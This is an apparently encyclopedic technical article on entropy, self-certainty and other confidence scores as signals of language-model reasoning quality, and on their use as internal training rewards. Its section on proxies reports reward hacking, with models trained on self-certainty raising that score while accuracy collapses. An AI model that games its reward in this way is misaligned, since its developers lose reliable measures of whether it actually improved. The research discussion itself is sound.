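# Output entropy as a measure of reasoning quality in language models

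## Token probabilities, entropy and the scores built from them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The output's entropy is low when one token takes nearly all of the probability, and it rises as more tokens share it. Claude Shannon introduced this measure of uncertainty in 1948, and a language model already produces the probabilities needed to calculate it each time it writes a token. Researchers have therefore asked whether low entropy indicates good reasoning, which would let a person or a training program tell sound solutions from unsound ones without an answer key.

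The practical reason to use entropy is that it avoids the work of checking answers. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that mathematics needs expert solutions to compare against, and code needs test suites and somewhere to run them. Entropy takes almost no extra computation once the model has written its answer. But entropy is defined without reference to whether the answer is true, so it can only work through a statistical link between how sure a model is and how often it is right. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats that link as a condition that has to hold on the task at hand, and adds that low entropy does not guarantee correct reasoning.

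Several scores, collectively called confidence, express this sureness as a number. By convention, higher confidence means a surer model.

### How a model writes

A model reads and writes text as tokens: whole words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks. Its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use, often holds more than 100,000 entries. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

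p(v) = exp(zᵥ / τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / τ)

Here zᵥ is the logit of token v and τ is the temperature, which the user sets. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature widens the differences between logits and concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while a higher one spreads it more evenly. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them does not change the probabilities. Whether the logits also contain an estimate of how well a line of reasoning will turn out is a separate question.

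The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can yield different responses on different tries. Greedy decoding instead takes the most likely token every time. Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including a special end marker. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) set out this chain rule formally in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

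Models that solve hard problems usually write out their working before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, can run to thousands of tokens. A base model has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict text. Developers then apply post-training: instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that base models generally have higher entropy than the instruction-tuned models of the same family, so an entropy value that is ordinary for one can be unusual for the other.

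### What counts as good reasoning

A response can reach the right answer, have valid steps that each follow from what came before, and be economical, without detours or repetition. It can easily have one of these qualities without the others. A model may reach the right number through two errors that cancel, or reason correctly for a page and make a mistake in the last line. Even a blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice test with four options.

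Nearly all studies of entropy assess reasoning only by the final answer, because a program can compare a number with an answer key. Judging the steps takes much more work. Some developers train process reward models to score each step of a solution, whereas outcome reward models score the finished response. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) note in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that reward models can need as many parameters as the model whose output they score. A reported link between entropy and reasoning quality is therefore almost always a link between entropy and final-answer accuracy, mostly on mathematics.

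Whether low entropy is a good sign depends on what quality means. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied which reasoning traces are worth training on. They summed the entropy of the most uncertain 0.5% of tokens in each trace and counted a high sum as good, on the view that such a trace has got through many difficult decision points. Training an 8-billion-parameter base model on the top fifth of a data set by this measure gave an average of 31.3% on seven sets of competition problems, against 23.9% for a random fifth and 11.8% for the bottom fifth. Picking the longest fifth gave 29.1%, so length accounts for a good part of the effect, since a sum over a fixed share of tokens grows with the number of tokens.

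### Entropy at a single token

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at one position:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Token entropy lies between zero and the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of four tokens, the maximum is log 4 = 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), reached when all four are equally probable. If the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the most likely token contributes 0.03 to the sum and each of the others 0.046, for a total of 0.17 nats. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.28 nats, close to the maximum.

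Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song proposed, starts from the opposite end and asks how far the distribution is from complete ignorance. Complete ignorance is the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. Self-certainty at one position is

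KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σᵥ log(V · p(v))

The peaked distribution above has a self-certainty of about 2.08, and the spread-out one about 0.12. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives KL(p ‖ U), which equals log V minus the token entropy. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally. The swap weights each token's term by its probability instead, so tokens that the model would almost never write have little effect on entropy.

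A simpler score is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. It is 0.96 for the peaked distribution and 0.10 for the spread-out one. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a similar score in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, the top logit minus the logit of a lower-ranked token, usually the twentieth.

### Scores for a whole response

A response of n tokens yields n distributions, which researchers need to reduce to one number. The main scores are listed below, where pₜ is the distribution at position t and yₜ is the token the model produced there.

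| Score | Formula | A surer model gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | (1/n) Σₜ H(pₜ) | a lower value |
| Summed log-probability | Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | a higher value |
| Mean log-probability | (1/n) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | a higher value |
| Whole-response probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | a higher value |
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) | a higher value |
| Top-two gap | mean over the answer tokens of (largest pₜ − second-largest pₜ) | a higher value |

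Perplexity is the exponential of minus the mean log-probability, so it ranks responses in the same order as the mean log-probability does. Whole-response probability is the exponential of the summed log-probability. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) list nearly all these scores as training rewards and describe them as different ways of formalising one idea.

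Log-probability depends on which token the model draws, while entropy, self-certainty and the top-two gap depend only on the distribution, either all of it or its largest probabilities. In the earlier example, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28 whichever token the model draws, but the negative log-probability is 0.92 for the most likely token and 2.30 for the least likely. *ETS* (2026) describes a response with a high mean log-probability as lying in a dense region of the model's distribution, meaning that it is typical text for that model.

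The families are connected because, if the model samples from its own distribution, the average negative log-probability of the sampled token equals the token entropy. In the example, this average is 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 1.28. A single draw is a poor estimate of the average. For the peaked distribution, whose entropy is 0.17, a draw has a 97% chance of giving 0.03 and a 3% chance of giving 4.61.

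The same relation holds for whole responses. Trajectory entropy is the entropy of the distribution over all the responses that the model might write to a prompt. Nobody can compute it by listing them, because there are infinitely many possible strings. By the chain rule of entropy, however, it equals the sum of the token entropies along a response, averaged over responses. One can therefore estimate it by sampling responses and averaging either their negative summed log-probabilities or their summed token entropies. Both estimates are right on average, but the one from token entropies varies less because it replaces each sampled token's negative log-probability with its exact mean. Amini and colleagues proved that, for the KL divergence between two models, the exact per-token calculation likewise never has more variance than the sampled one. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing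 and Reasoning* (2026) applies the same approach to the entropy of the next several tokens, and reports that two to four sampled continuations were enough.

Papers in this field often use "trajectory-level entropy" for a score based on the log-probability of a single response, rather than for the entropy of the model's distribution over responses. The usage goes back to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which described the trajectory-level and token-level calculations as two estimators of one entropy. Its trajectory-level score for a single response is the response's summed log-probability. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang and colleagues) divided this sum by the number of tokens and kept the name, and He and colleagues also use the name for the divided version, so in both papers "trajectory-level entropy" is the mean log-probability.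 The distinction matters for ranking because a score can only rank responses by how it varies between them, and that variation is noise when the aim is to estimate the model's entropy on a prompt.

### What else moves the scores

Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities because each token multiplies the total by a number below one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003, and one of 1,000 tokens about 10⁻⁴⁶. Ranking responses by probability therefore favors short ones, regardless of quality. The usual remedy, which *MARS* (2024) credits to Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales in 2021, is to raise the product to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. This gives the exponential of the mean log-probability. The resulting scores no longer form a probability distribution over responses, and *Language Model Cascades* (2024)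 found that averaging can overcorrect, making short responses look too uncertain.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured both biases on Llama 3.1 8B by fitting a straight line to each score against response length. They used 2,000 examples from each of several data sets for translation, summarisation and grade-school mathematics. Whole-response probability made longer outputs look less certain. Perplexity and mean token entropy, which are supposed to cancel the effect of length, made longer outputs look more certain. In translation, length had almost no relation to quality, so the trend was a distortion. In grade-school mathematics, accuracy tended to fall with length (they show this on another model, Gemma 2 9B), so perplexity and mean token entropy made longer answers look more certain even though they tended to be less accurate. Their correction subtracts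 the fitted line from each score.

Self-certainty may be less sensitive to response length than other scores. Kang and colleagues plotted several scores against length for 64 responses to each question of a mathematics benchmark, and every score except self-certainty rose with length. This evidence comes from one model and one benchmark. The effect of length also depends on whether a score sums or averages token entropies, which can differ between papers that use the same name for it. Agarwal and colleagues reward a response with minus the *sum* of its token entropies. An extra token can never raise this reward, so it favours short responses. A table by He and colleagues lists the same reward divided by length, which removes that incentive.

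Probabilities add up to one, so at most 100 tokens can have a probability of 1% or more, however large the vocabulary. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) gives the general bound that no more than 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so with 100,000 tokens, at least 99.9% of its terms come from tokens with probabilities below 1%.

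Suppose the favourite in the toy example stays at 0.97, but the other three tokens have probabilities of 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001 instead of 0.01 each. Entropy falls only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.14, while self-certainty nearly doubles, from 2.08 to 4.10. A reader of the model's output would hardly notice any difference. When one token dominates, self-certainty is roughly the top logit minus the average logit, less a constant. Lowering the logits of thousands of irrelevant tokens therefore raises self-certainty, which has no upper limit.

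Computed probabilities are also least reliable in the tail. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) shows that small errors in the logits barely change the log-probability of a near-certain token but carry over almost in full to that of a rare one. Averaging over a whole vocabulary probably cancels much of this error if the errors are independent. Zhou and colleagues avoid the far tail by averaging over only the 20 most likely tokens, so their self-certainty is a somewhat different quantity from the original.

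**Temperature.** At a temperature of 0.5, the distribution 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 becomes 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03, and its entropy drops from 1.28 to 1.08 with no change in the model. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same temperature. A less obvious problem arises when researchers sample at a low temperature but score the response with the model's original probabilities. The average negative log-probability then no longer equals the token entropy. In this example it is 1.14, because the most likely tokens are sampled more often than their original probabilities imply. Truncation causes a similar problem. Kang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and dropped the least likely tokens once the rest held 90% of the probability. A dropped token has a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so self-certainty has to be computed from the distribution before truncation.

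Averaging over the whole response gives a comma the same weight as a token in the final answer. If a trace has 2,000 tokens and the answer takes five of them, the answer gets 0.25% of the weight. A mean can also hide a few very uncertain tokens. If 990 tokens have an entropy of 0.05 and ten have an entropy of 2, the mean is 0.07, the same as if every token had an entropy of 0.07. The form of the text also affects the score. Zhou and colleagues compared kinds of token across five models and found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation were more certain on average than ordinary words, and that the later pieces of a word were more certain than its first piece. A response can therefore get a higher confidence score by containing more formulas.

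Some researchers therefore score only part of the response. The top-two gap in He and colleagues' list covers only the answer tokens. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) averages self-certainty over one proposed reasoning step at a time. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several selections of tokens. It found that confidence correlated best with accuracy near the end of the response, especially on the final answer, and hardly at all in the early tokens.

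### Agreement among answers

All the scores so far measure uncertainty about wording as well as content. If a model gives similar probabilities to "so we get 12" and "the answer is 12", its token entropy will be high where the two phrasings diverge, even though both give the same answer. Two other measures exclude differences in wording by sampling several responses and comparing their conclusions.

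Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, takes the most frequent final answer among several responses to a question. If six of ten responses end in 12, three in 15 and one in 7, it picks 12. Zhao and colleagues note that the usual rule is a plurality rather than a majority, so the most common answer wins even with less than half the votes. The winning answer's share of the votes can serve as a confidence score. The method needs answers that a program can extract and compare, so it is awkward to use for proofs, essays or computer code.

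Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that samples a group of responses to one question and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other, as judged by simple text rules or a small language model. The method treats each cluster's share of the responses as its probability and computes the Shannon entropy of those shares. In the example above, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. It would be zero if all ten responses meant the same thing, even if they were worded differently. Semantic entropy takes more computing time than token entropy, because it needs ten responses to the question instead of one. Like confidence, agreement between responses doesn't rule out an error that the model makes consistently.

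### How to judge a score

A confidence score can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Halving every score of a calibrated model ruins its calibration but doesn't change the ranking. Mean token entropy and self-certainty are not probabilities of being right, so calibration applies to them only after a fitted function converts them to probabilities.

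The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

AUROC depends heavily on the pool from which the two responses are drawn. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are correct and all ten have a score of one. On the hard question, one response is correct and all ten have a score of zero. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question, where the ten scores are identical. Such a score can separate easy questions from hard ones but doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same question.

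Accuracy after selection is not a substitute for the AUROC. In another of their examples, four of five responses give the same wrong answer and score one each, while the single correct response scores two. The correct response ranks above all the wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1, but a vote weighted by the scores selects the wrong answer by four to two.

Papers report the model's own accuracy as pass@1, the chance that one sampled response is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. A model that solves a problem in a fifth of independent samples has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 83%. The gap between the two shows how much accuracy a good method of choosing among the samples could gain. Comparing them also helps show whether training has enabled a model to solve new problems or has only made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, which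 raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged for large k.

### From a score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely. A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer against a known solution or running a test. An internal reward comes only from the model's own probabilities or from agreement among its own answers. Any of the confidence scores above can serve as an internal reward.

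Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that compares responses to the same prompt. The model writes a group of responses, each response i receives a reward rᵢ, and the method computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes tokens more likely if their response has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. It limits the size of each change and usually adds a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If one of four responses is correct, and a verifier gives it a reward of 1 and the others 0, the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. To train on confidence, Zhao and colleagues replace the reward rᵢ with self-certainty, without changing the rest of the algorithm.

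Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in such rewards. If four responses have self-certainties of 15.2, 15.1, 15.0 and 14.9, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A difference of one or two per cent in confidence therefore affects the model's training about as strongly as the difference between right and wrong answers did when the reward was correctness. Because responses are compared only within a group, differences in score between easy and hard questions cancel out, and the training signal depends only on how well the score separates right from wrong responses to the same question.

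A score that predicts correctness may stop doing so once a model is trained to raise it. Proxies in general have this weakness, which in machine learning is usually called reward hacking. The model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the measure without getting better at the task. Optimisation pressure on a score ranges from light, when it is used to pick the best of a few samples, to heavy, when a model is trained on it for many steps. Confidence can be exploited because text can be predictable without being right. Kang and colleagues found that, even without such training, perplexity favoured responses that never reached an answer, many of which were repetitive or rambling. For semantic entropy, Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that a model could settle on its most frequent answer without careful reasoning, and they exclude from training the questions on which entropy is already very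 low or still very high.

Zhang and colleagues prove in *No Free Lunch* that, under simplifying assumptions, training on these rewards lowers the model's entropy. Whether accuracy improves as well has to be tested. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, note that using a statistic for selecting responses as a reward assumes that it stays informative while the model changes. When they trained three models with mean self-certainty as the only reward, accuracy rose at first on all three. On two, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero.

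## The argument that logits encode the value of a line of reasoning

One body of theory gives a reason to expect the link between confidence and correctness, though the link could be a coincidence of particular models and benchmarks. A standard result in reinforcement learning describes how an ideal decision-maker turns estimates of future reward into action probabilities, using the same softmax that turns a language model's logits into token probabilities. If a trained model's logits are estimates of this kind, the model already contains a rating of where each line of reasoning leads, and developers could use that rating instead of training a separate reward model. The algebra is correct, but the argument is limited by what the reward turns out to be and by how little of it can be recovered from entropy.

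### Writing as a series of decisions

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to text model writing as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the current state contains everything relevant to the next choice. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action a is the next token. Appending a to s always produces the same next state, s′. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, so a language model's next-token distribution is a policy. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each token in its context, and the reward of a response is the sum over its tokens. If only the final answer is scored, every token before the last has a reward of zero.

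The value of a state is the expected reward from following a policy from that state onwards. A good estimate would show whether a half-finished proof is worth continuing. Such estimates are hard to learn because the number of states grows exponentially with length, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token texts, and even a small rewording can produce a state that never occurred in training.

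### Why the optimal policy is a softmax

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy always takes the action with the highest value. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the reward at every step, equal to a coefficient α times the policy's token entropy. The soft Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected future reward, including entropy bonuses, from writing token a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

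Suppose the Q-values in a state are known. The policy then has to choose the probabilities that maximise

Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) + α H(π)

To solve this, define two quantities:

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

p(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

The first makes the probabilities in the second add up to one. Rearranging the second gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log p(a | s), and putting this into the objective reduces it to

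V(s) − α KL(π ‖ p)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore p, and V(s) is the most any policy can achieve. Since p is the softmax of the Q-values, α acts as the sampling temperature.

If α = 1 and two tokens have Q-values of 2 and 0, their optimal probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The value of the state is 2.13, the sum of the expected Q-value (1.76) and the entropy bonus (0.37).

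One more equation connects the steps. Writing a token earns its immediate reward and leads to the next state, so

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

This is the soft Bellman equation. The value after the end marker is zero, so one can work backwards from the last token to find every Q-value and, from those, the optimal policy.

### Every model is optimal for some reward

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, ran this derivation in reverse, treating the logits of any language model as Q-values. Sampling from the model at temperature α is then the optimal policy for those values. The logits at the next position give V(s′), and r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) gives a reward for which the model is optimal. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, reward functions and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one-to-one, so any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-function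 for some reward.

Rafailov and colleagues wanted to explain direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. The method raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model, usually the model before training. In that setting, the preference data tie the reward to something people want. For an arbitrary model, they warn that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved, and they treat fine-tuning as the way to match it to human preferences.

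The theorem also applies to a network with random weights, which is the optimal policy for a reward that favours the meaningless text it produces, and to a model trained only on false arithmetic. The reward need not be related to correctness, so a useful version of the argument has to account for what the model learned from.

### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make that step with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert who is assumed to be pursuing it. In the offline version, the only evidence is a fixed set of demonstrations, here the texts in the training data. The method looks for the reward that maximises

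(reward of the demonstrations) − (the most that any policy could obtain, entropy bonus included)

The subtraction rules out the trivial answer of giving everything a high reward. For a given prompt, the second term is V(s₁), the value of the first state. Li and colleagues then write the unknown reward as Q(s, a) − V(s′), a substitution known as the inverse soft Bellman operator. For a demonstration of H tokens, the objective becomes

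Σₕ [Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ₊₁)] − V(s₁) = Σₕ [Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ)] = α Σₕ log π(aₕ | sₕ)

The first equality only regroups the V terms, given that the value after the last token is zero. The last expression is α times the log-probability of the demonstration, which next-token training maximises. The same logits therefore solve both problems.

Applying the same operator to a trained model's logits gives what Li and colleagues call the endogenous reward:

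r̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s′) = α log π̂(a | s) + V̂(s) − V̂(s′)

When one adds this up over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes to

α log π̂(response | prompt) + V̂(s₁)

The second term depends only on the prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks responses to the same question by their summed log-probability, which is an ordinary confidence score. The proof justifies using that score only to the extent that its assumptions hold.

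### What the error bounds guarantee

Li and colleagues measure how well the model has imitated the expert by ε, the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probability for any token in any state. Their first bound concerns the probability that one response beats another, which they calculate by applying a logistic function to the difference between the two responses' rewards. They show that the endogenous reward gets this probability wrong by at most αHε/2. With α = 1 and a response length H of 1,000 tokens, ε would have to be below 0.002 for the bound to exclude anything, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than one. Because ε is a maximum over the entire vocabulary, a single badly estimated rare token is enough to push it above 0.002.

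The second bound is the basis for the paper's claim that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward improves the model. The base model falls short of the expert's true reward by at most order H²ε. After training on the endogenous reward, the shortfall is at most order Hε. The base model's bound grows quadratically because errors compound. One odd token puts the model in a state unlike its training text, where further errors are more likely. Doubling the length of a response therefore quadruples the base model's bound but only doubles the trained model's.

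Both are upper limits on error, and a smaller limit does not show that the error itself is smaller. Li and colleagues also derive the reward with an entropy bonus but then maximise it without one. Since the total reward is the log-probability plus a constant, the policy that maximises it always produces the single most probable response. With the bonus kept at its original size, the optimal policy is the base model itself and training changes nothing. The promised gain therefore comes entirely from sharpening, which means moving probability towards responses to which the model already gives high probability. Li and colleagues show that repeating the procedure brings no further gain, because the new policy is already optimal for its own reward.

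The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the sharpening. If the penalty has weight c, the optimal policy raises each response's original probability to the power 1 + α/c and rescales the results to sum to 1. With c equal to α, responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The responses keep their ranking, so if the most probable one is wrong, it becomes even more probable.

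### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model picks the better of two responses. They computed the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with prompting the same model as a judge and with reward models that other groups had trained on preference data. The table gives accuracy in per cent; random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average over difficulty levels |
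|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Same model, asked whether a response is good | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Same model, asked to compare two responses | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

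The endogenous reward needs no training, yet its average score matches that of the trained reward models, mostly because it does well on chat and safety. On mathematics and code, where reasoning matters most, it is only a few points better than chance, and on mathematics it does slightly worse than asking the model directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has also been through post-training, so its success cannot be credited to next-token prediction on raw text alone.

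In the training experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from a frozen copy of the same model. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gain was largest on Minerva (12.1% to 22.8%) and smallest on the AIME 2024 competition problems (19.0% to 20.4%). On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.4%. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so the experiment does not show how much a verifiable reward or another confidence score would have achieved. In the sample response they print, the original model starts writing Python code and makes up its output, whereas the trained model gives a short, clean solution. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tidier responses.

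Li and colleagues' implementation departs from the theory by multiplying each token's reward by a discount that shrinks along the response, on the grounds that earlier tokens influence later ones. In the training run the factor is 0.95 per token, so the first 59 tokens of a long response carry 95% of the weight and the final answer carries almost none. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found that confidence in the early tokens hardly correlated with accuracy. Discounting also stops the intermediate values from cancelling, so the score in the experiments is a discounted log-probability minus a weighted average of later state values. The results do not show which of these two parts is responsible for them.

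### Frequency as a stand-in for quality

The proof assumes that the expert is the entropy-regularised optimal policy for the true reward. In pretraining, the expert is everyone who wrote the training text. If they were all optimal in this sense, the true reward of a response would equal α times the log of its frequency, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. The proof therefore assumes its own conclusion, that probable text is good text.

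Real authors make mistakes, copy each other's mistakes and write for purposes other than being right. Even when most of them are right, the most common response can be wrong, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways. Suppose 60% of the responses to a question are correct but spread evenly over 100 wordings, while 5% repeat one wrong answer word for word. Each correct wording has a probability of only 0.6%, so the wrong answer gets a higher endogenous reward than any correct one. Majority voting would choose correctly here, because it counts different wordings of the same answer together.

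Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that the model might reward itself for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are false or socially harmful, and suggest occasional corrections from people or rule-based checks.

Length affects the inferred value in the same way. The derivation gives all responses the same length H by padding the shorter ones. If padding is certain to follow the end marker, its log-probability is zero and it adds nothing to the sum. Padding therefore makes responses of different lengths formally comparable, but summing log-probabilities still favors short ones. The optimal-author assumption would then imply that a long, careful proof is worth less than a short guess, because any particular long text is improbable.

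### The level of value and its spread

Adding the same number to every logit in a state does not change the probabilities, so the text the model produces and the training loss stay the same. Next-token training therefore does not favor one such number over another. But adding 5 to every logit raises the state's value, V(s), by 5, lowers the apparent reward for reaching the state by 5, and raises the reward for every token written there by 5.

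This does no harm for complete responses to the same prompt, because the changes cancel in the sum. But it undermines comparisons of two half-finished solutions by their values. Likelihood training determines which next token is better in a given state, and by how much, but not whether the state is promising.

In *Supervised Optimism Correction*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat the logits of fine-tuned models as Q-values. They argue that these values can be inflated in states that the training data hardly cover, which misleads a search for high-probability solutions. To correct this, they add a loss that pushes up the state value V(s) along the demonstrated solutions. The ordinary loss cannot do this, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves that loss unchanged.

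Entropy has the same blind spot, and it would remain even if the logits were perfect values. The equation V(s) = Σₐ p(a | s) Q(s, a) + αH, rearranged, gives

H = (V(s) − average Q-value) / α

Entropy depends on the differences between Q-values, so adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves it unchanged. With α = 1 and two possible tokens, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether both tokens have a Q-value of 10 or both have −10, even though either choice leads to success in the first case and to failure in the second. Low entropy is just as ambiguous. If one token has a Q-value of −10 and the other −30, the entropy is almost zero because the model almost always picks the first, though both are bad options.

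Any score that depends only on the next-token probabilities in one state has this limitation, including self-certainty and the gap between the top two probabilities. Entropy measures how much the choice of the next token matters according to the model's implicit reward, so it can be low even when the calculation is bound to fail.

Even a correctly learned soft value would not be the probability of success. If the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, then with a plain entropy bonus the value of a state is α log Σ exp(reward / α), summed over every possible completion. Each nonsensical completion adds to the sum, so the value partly counts how much text could still follow. The version of Rafailov and colleagues, which penalises distance from a reference model, behaves better. Its value is α log(1 − q + q·exp(1/α)), where q is the reference model's chance of reaching a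 right answer from that state. With α = 1, this gives 0.93 for q = 0.9 and 0.16 for q = 0.1. The quantity that tracks progress is then the ratio of a trained model's token probability to the reference model's, which depends on training with a meaningful reward.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, accept the soft-Q interpretation of a language model but estimate the values with a tree search instead of taking them from the logits. They explore many continuations of each reasoning step, check the final answers against known ones, and train the model so that its implicit values match the results. Three rounds of training raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct from 74.6% to 80.6% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and from 22.5% to 26.5% on the harder MATH benchmark. Before training, the logits evidently did not contain all the information the search provided.

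### Agreement between models

Although training does not fix the level of the logits, different models might end up with similar levels. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*. They show that, during supervised fine-tuning, the logits equal the Q-values of an implicit reward plus an offset that depends only on the state. They assume that, for most pairs of states, the offsets differ less than the true values do. If so, the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is V(s) at α = 1, should rank states sensibly.

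To test this, they split a set of chat data into four parts and fine-tuned the Llama-3 base model on each. They also included Llama-3-instruct and Zephyr, which was built from a different pretrained model. They sampled one solution to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, divided the solutions into steps, and used the log-sum-exp at the end of every step to rank the same steps by each model. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was positive for every pair of models and close to 1 among the four fine-tuned on parts of the same data.

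Wang and colleagues take this as indirect confirmation that the logits behave like a value function. But the four closest models started from identical parameters, so they would share their offsets even if the offsets were meaningless. The positive correlation with Zephyr is more informative, since a common starting point cannot explain it. Still, two models can agree because both respond to a step's position, its final symbol or how common its wording is, or because both make the same common mistake. The experiment did not test whether the rankings matched the correctness of the steps or the success of the solutions. A more direct test would be to continue each partial solution many times and measure whether a higher log-sum-exp goes with more correct answers.

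### Implicit and explicit reward models

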